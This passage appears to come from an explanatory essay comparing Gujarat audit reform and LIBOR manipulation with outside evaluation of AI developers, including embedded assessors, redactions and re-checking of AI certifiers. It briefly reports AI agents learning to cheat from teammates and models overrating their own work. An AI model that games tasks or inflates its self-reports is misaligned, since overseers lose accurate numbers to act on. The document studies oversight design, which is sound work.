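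Two other weaknesses matter less. Between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but correcting for this left the main result almost unchanged. Auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards, which is a form of baseline shifting. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to do this more under the new system. If they did, the audits would understate the system's effect.

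### What carries over to AI agents

Much as in the old Gujarat system, a company that needs a favourable report on its AI often picks and pays the evaluator. In the running example, suppose the company's clients will accept the agent only if an outside marker certifies the invoice test. The clients could choose the marker at random from an approved list, pay the marker a fixed fee from a common fund, and have someone else re-mark 20% of the answers.

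At that rate, a marker who falsifies ten marks has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. If a false mark is worth G to the marker and the penalty for each one caught is F, the marker expects to lose by cheating only if 0.2F > G, so the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. Losing all future work from the common fund might be enough, but losing the fee for one test probably wouldn't be.

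The size of the improvement in Gujarat is a poor guide to what similar reforms would achieve in AI. A company that copies only one of the system's four parts can't expect the effect of all four. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while far fewer organisations can assess a leading AI developer. Random assignment does little when there are only three candidates and they all know the client. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, whereas many AI evaluations have no comparable authority behind them.

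Re-checks work well for some baselines and badly for others. Two teams can take readings from the same chimney within days of each other, and two markers can score the same invoice. But a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe involves no reading to repeat, so a second team can check only the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### LIBOR and the people who supply the numbers

The auditors in Gujarat had no stake in the factories, but the banks that supplied the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, stood to gain or lose money depending on where it was set. LIBOR determined the interest on contracts worth several hundred trillion dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted an estimate of the rate at which it could borrow from other banks, which did not have to be based on an actual loan. LIBOR was the average of these estimates after the highest and lowest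 quarters were removed.

A single bank could still move the average even though the highest and lowest answers were dropped. Suppose 16 banks give answers spaced 0.01 percentage points apart, and the bank with the lowest answer switches to the highest. Its own answer is dropped in both cases, but the average rises by 0.01 percentage points because the switch changes which of the other answers are averaged. On contracts worth $10 billion, that is $250,000 for each three-month interest period. Banks that coordinate can move the average further.

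In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to settle US and British investigations. Its traders had asked colleagues to submit rates that suited the traders' bets. During the financial crisis, Barclays had also submitted artificially low rates to avoid looking weak. Other large banks later paid penalties for similar conduct.

The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, ran the Libor benchmark until 2014, when an independent company took over after an official review. The EU's Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 separates the contributor, who supplies data, from the administrator, who controls how a benchmark is produced. Administrators must use data from real transactions where it is available and suitable. If a trading desk supplies the data, the administrator must also look for corroborating data from other sources.

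LIBOR failed even under an independent administrator. Banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan it was meant to measure, so honest contributors often had to guess too. The last dollar panel closed in June 2023, and the main replacement is calculated from actual overnight loans.

The same thing could happen with the staff error rate in the running example. If the agent scores the sample and a manager signs the result, the agent is the contributor and the manager is the administrator. The manager's independence helps little unless they also look at some of the invoices.

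### Self-ratings at an AI developer

AI developers supply some of the numbers that others use to judge their safety. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

It is hard to tell whether such ratings are too high or too low. Africa and Ting's models overrated their own summaries even when a higher rating brought no benefit. If Claude similarly overrates its share of the work, the true figure is below 26%, and a limit on AI-led research would take effect too early. But a developer under such a limit chooses the rating instructions and would benefit from a figure that is too low. People who don't know the model's ratings could score a random sample of the same projects to measure the error.

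METR, an outside organization, has already checked Anthropic's account of the pace of its research. In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

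METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, and that the baseline accounted for a large part of the uncertainty. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Possible reasons for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

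A faulty baseline could distort the ratio of the current rate of improvement to the earlier one. If capabilities now improve by 14 points a year and the earlier rate was 10, the ratio is 1.4. If the earlier rate is wrongly recorded as 7, the ratio becomes 2 with the current rate unchanged.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR could make these checks because Anthropic had let METR's staff work inside the company. Outside testers used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound.

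Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give those two assessors' terms, which differ a good deal from METR's terms at Anthropic.

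| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, and approved employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
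| What the company may remove from a report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. All three teams in the table may tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

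OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

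Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also restrict its use of conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who knows that a baseline is wrong could therefore point Apollo to the evidence, but Apollo could not publish the claim on the employee's word alone.

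These arrangements handle payment better than the old Gujarat system did. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for assessing the company's research, only free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

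The companies still choose their assessors, and access can be as valuable to an evaluator as a fee. An organisation that built its reputation on working inside a developer would suffer if it were not invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes OpenAI will grant it broader access in early 2027. This doesn't mean that any of these assessors will soften a report. METR has criticised Anthropic's work more than once, though its staff presumably expected to need access again.

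Nobody re-checks the assessors' work, and redaction makes it hard to do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that report, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White declined to provide the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

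The Gujarat re-checks suggest a compromise. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could repeat a random part of the first one's analysis and publish only whether the results agreed. Anthropic would have to trust one more group with its secrets, but the public would no longer depend on a single evaluator's reading of the evidence. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the second evaluator, so that it didn't owe its position to the company.

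### AI agents as certifiers

An AI agent could do much of this checking at far lower cost. It can read every invoice instead of a sample, and a company can run it on site without showing the documents to anyone.

Experiments by Vaid in November 2026 suggest that an agent that certifies other agents may also learn to cheat from them. The experiments covered about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that had learned to cheat from a teammate also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

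Vaid's agents were doing tasks, not certifying other agents' work, so the effect on certifiers is an inference. But a certifier reads the same kind of record through which the cheating spread. If it reads a hundred reports in which an agent skipped hard invoices and nobody objected, it may come to treat skipping as normal.

Some parts of the Gujarat system work with AI certifiers. Software can assign a certifier to each job at random, so that the agent can't learn to tailor its work to a particular one. Each certifier can start with no memory of earlier jobs and no access to earlier verdicts. Using models from different developers makes a shared blind spot less likely, though still possible. Bonuses are least likely to transfer, because an AI certifier may not respond to them.

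People still need to re-check a certifier's work, and the number of re-checks depends on how low an error rate they need to detect. Suppose a certifier approves 1,000 invoices and a manager re-marks a random 50. If 10% of the approvals are wrong, the manager will almost certainly find at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%, and the manager would have to re-mark about 260 invoices to raise it to 95%. A company that worries about rare but expensive errors should therefore re-check extra invoices from among the largest.

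### When self-certification is good enough

Outside certification is expensive and slow. The fixed fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of the re-checks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR's review of the August Risk Report appeared in November. No outsider working at that pace could confirm a spending total before every purchase. Some information also becomes dangerous or commercially worthless if too many people see it.

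Self-certification can also produce the right answer. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about its July models. The people who build a system usually know best where its measurements go wrong.

A company that trades only its own money can let its staff certify the account's peak value, as long as the agent can't access the record. If clients or the public would bear the loss from a false number, someone they trust should choose the certifier.

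Many companies could have their own enforcer track the spending total and the peak from minute to minute, and have an outsider check the figures for randomly chosen days against the bank's and the broker's records. The outsider needs to see only a few days' figures, so the cost and the loss of confidentiality stay small. The company's staff must not know in advance which days will be checked.
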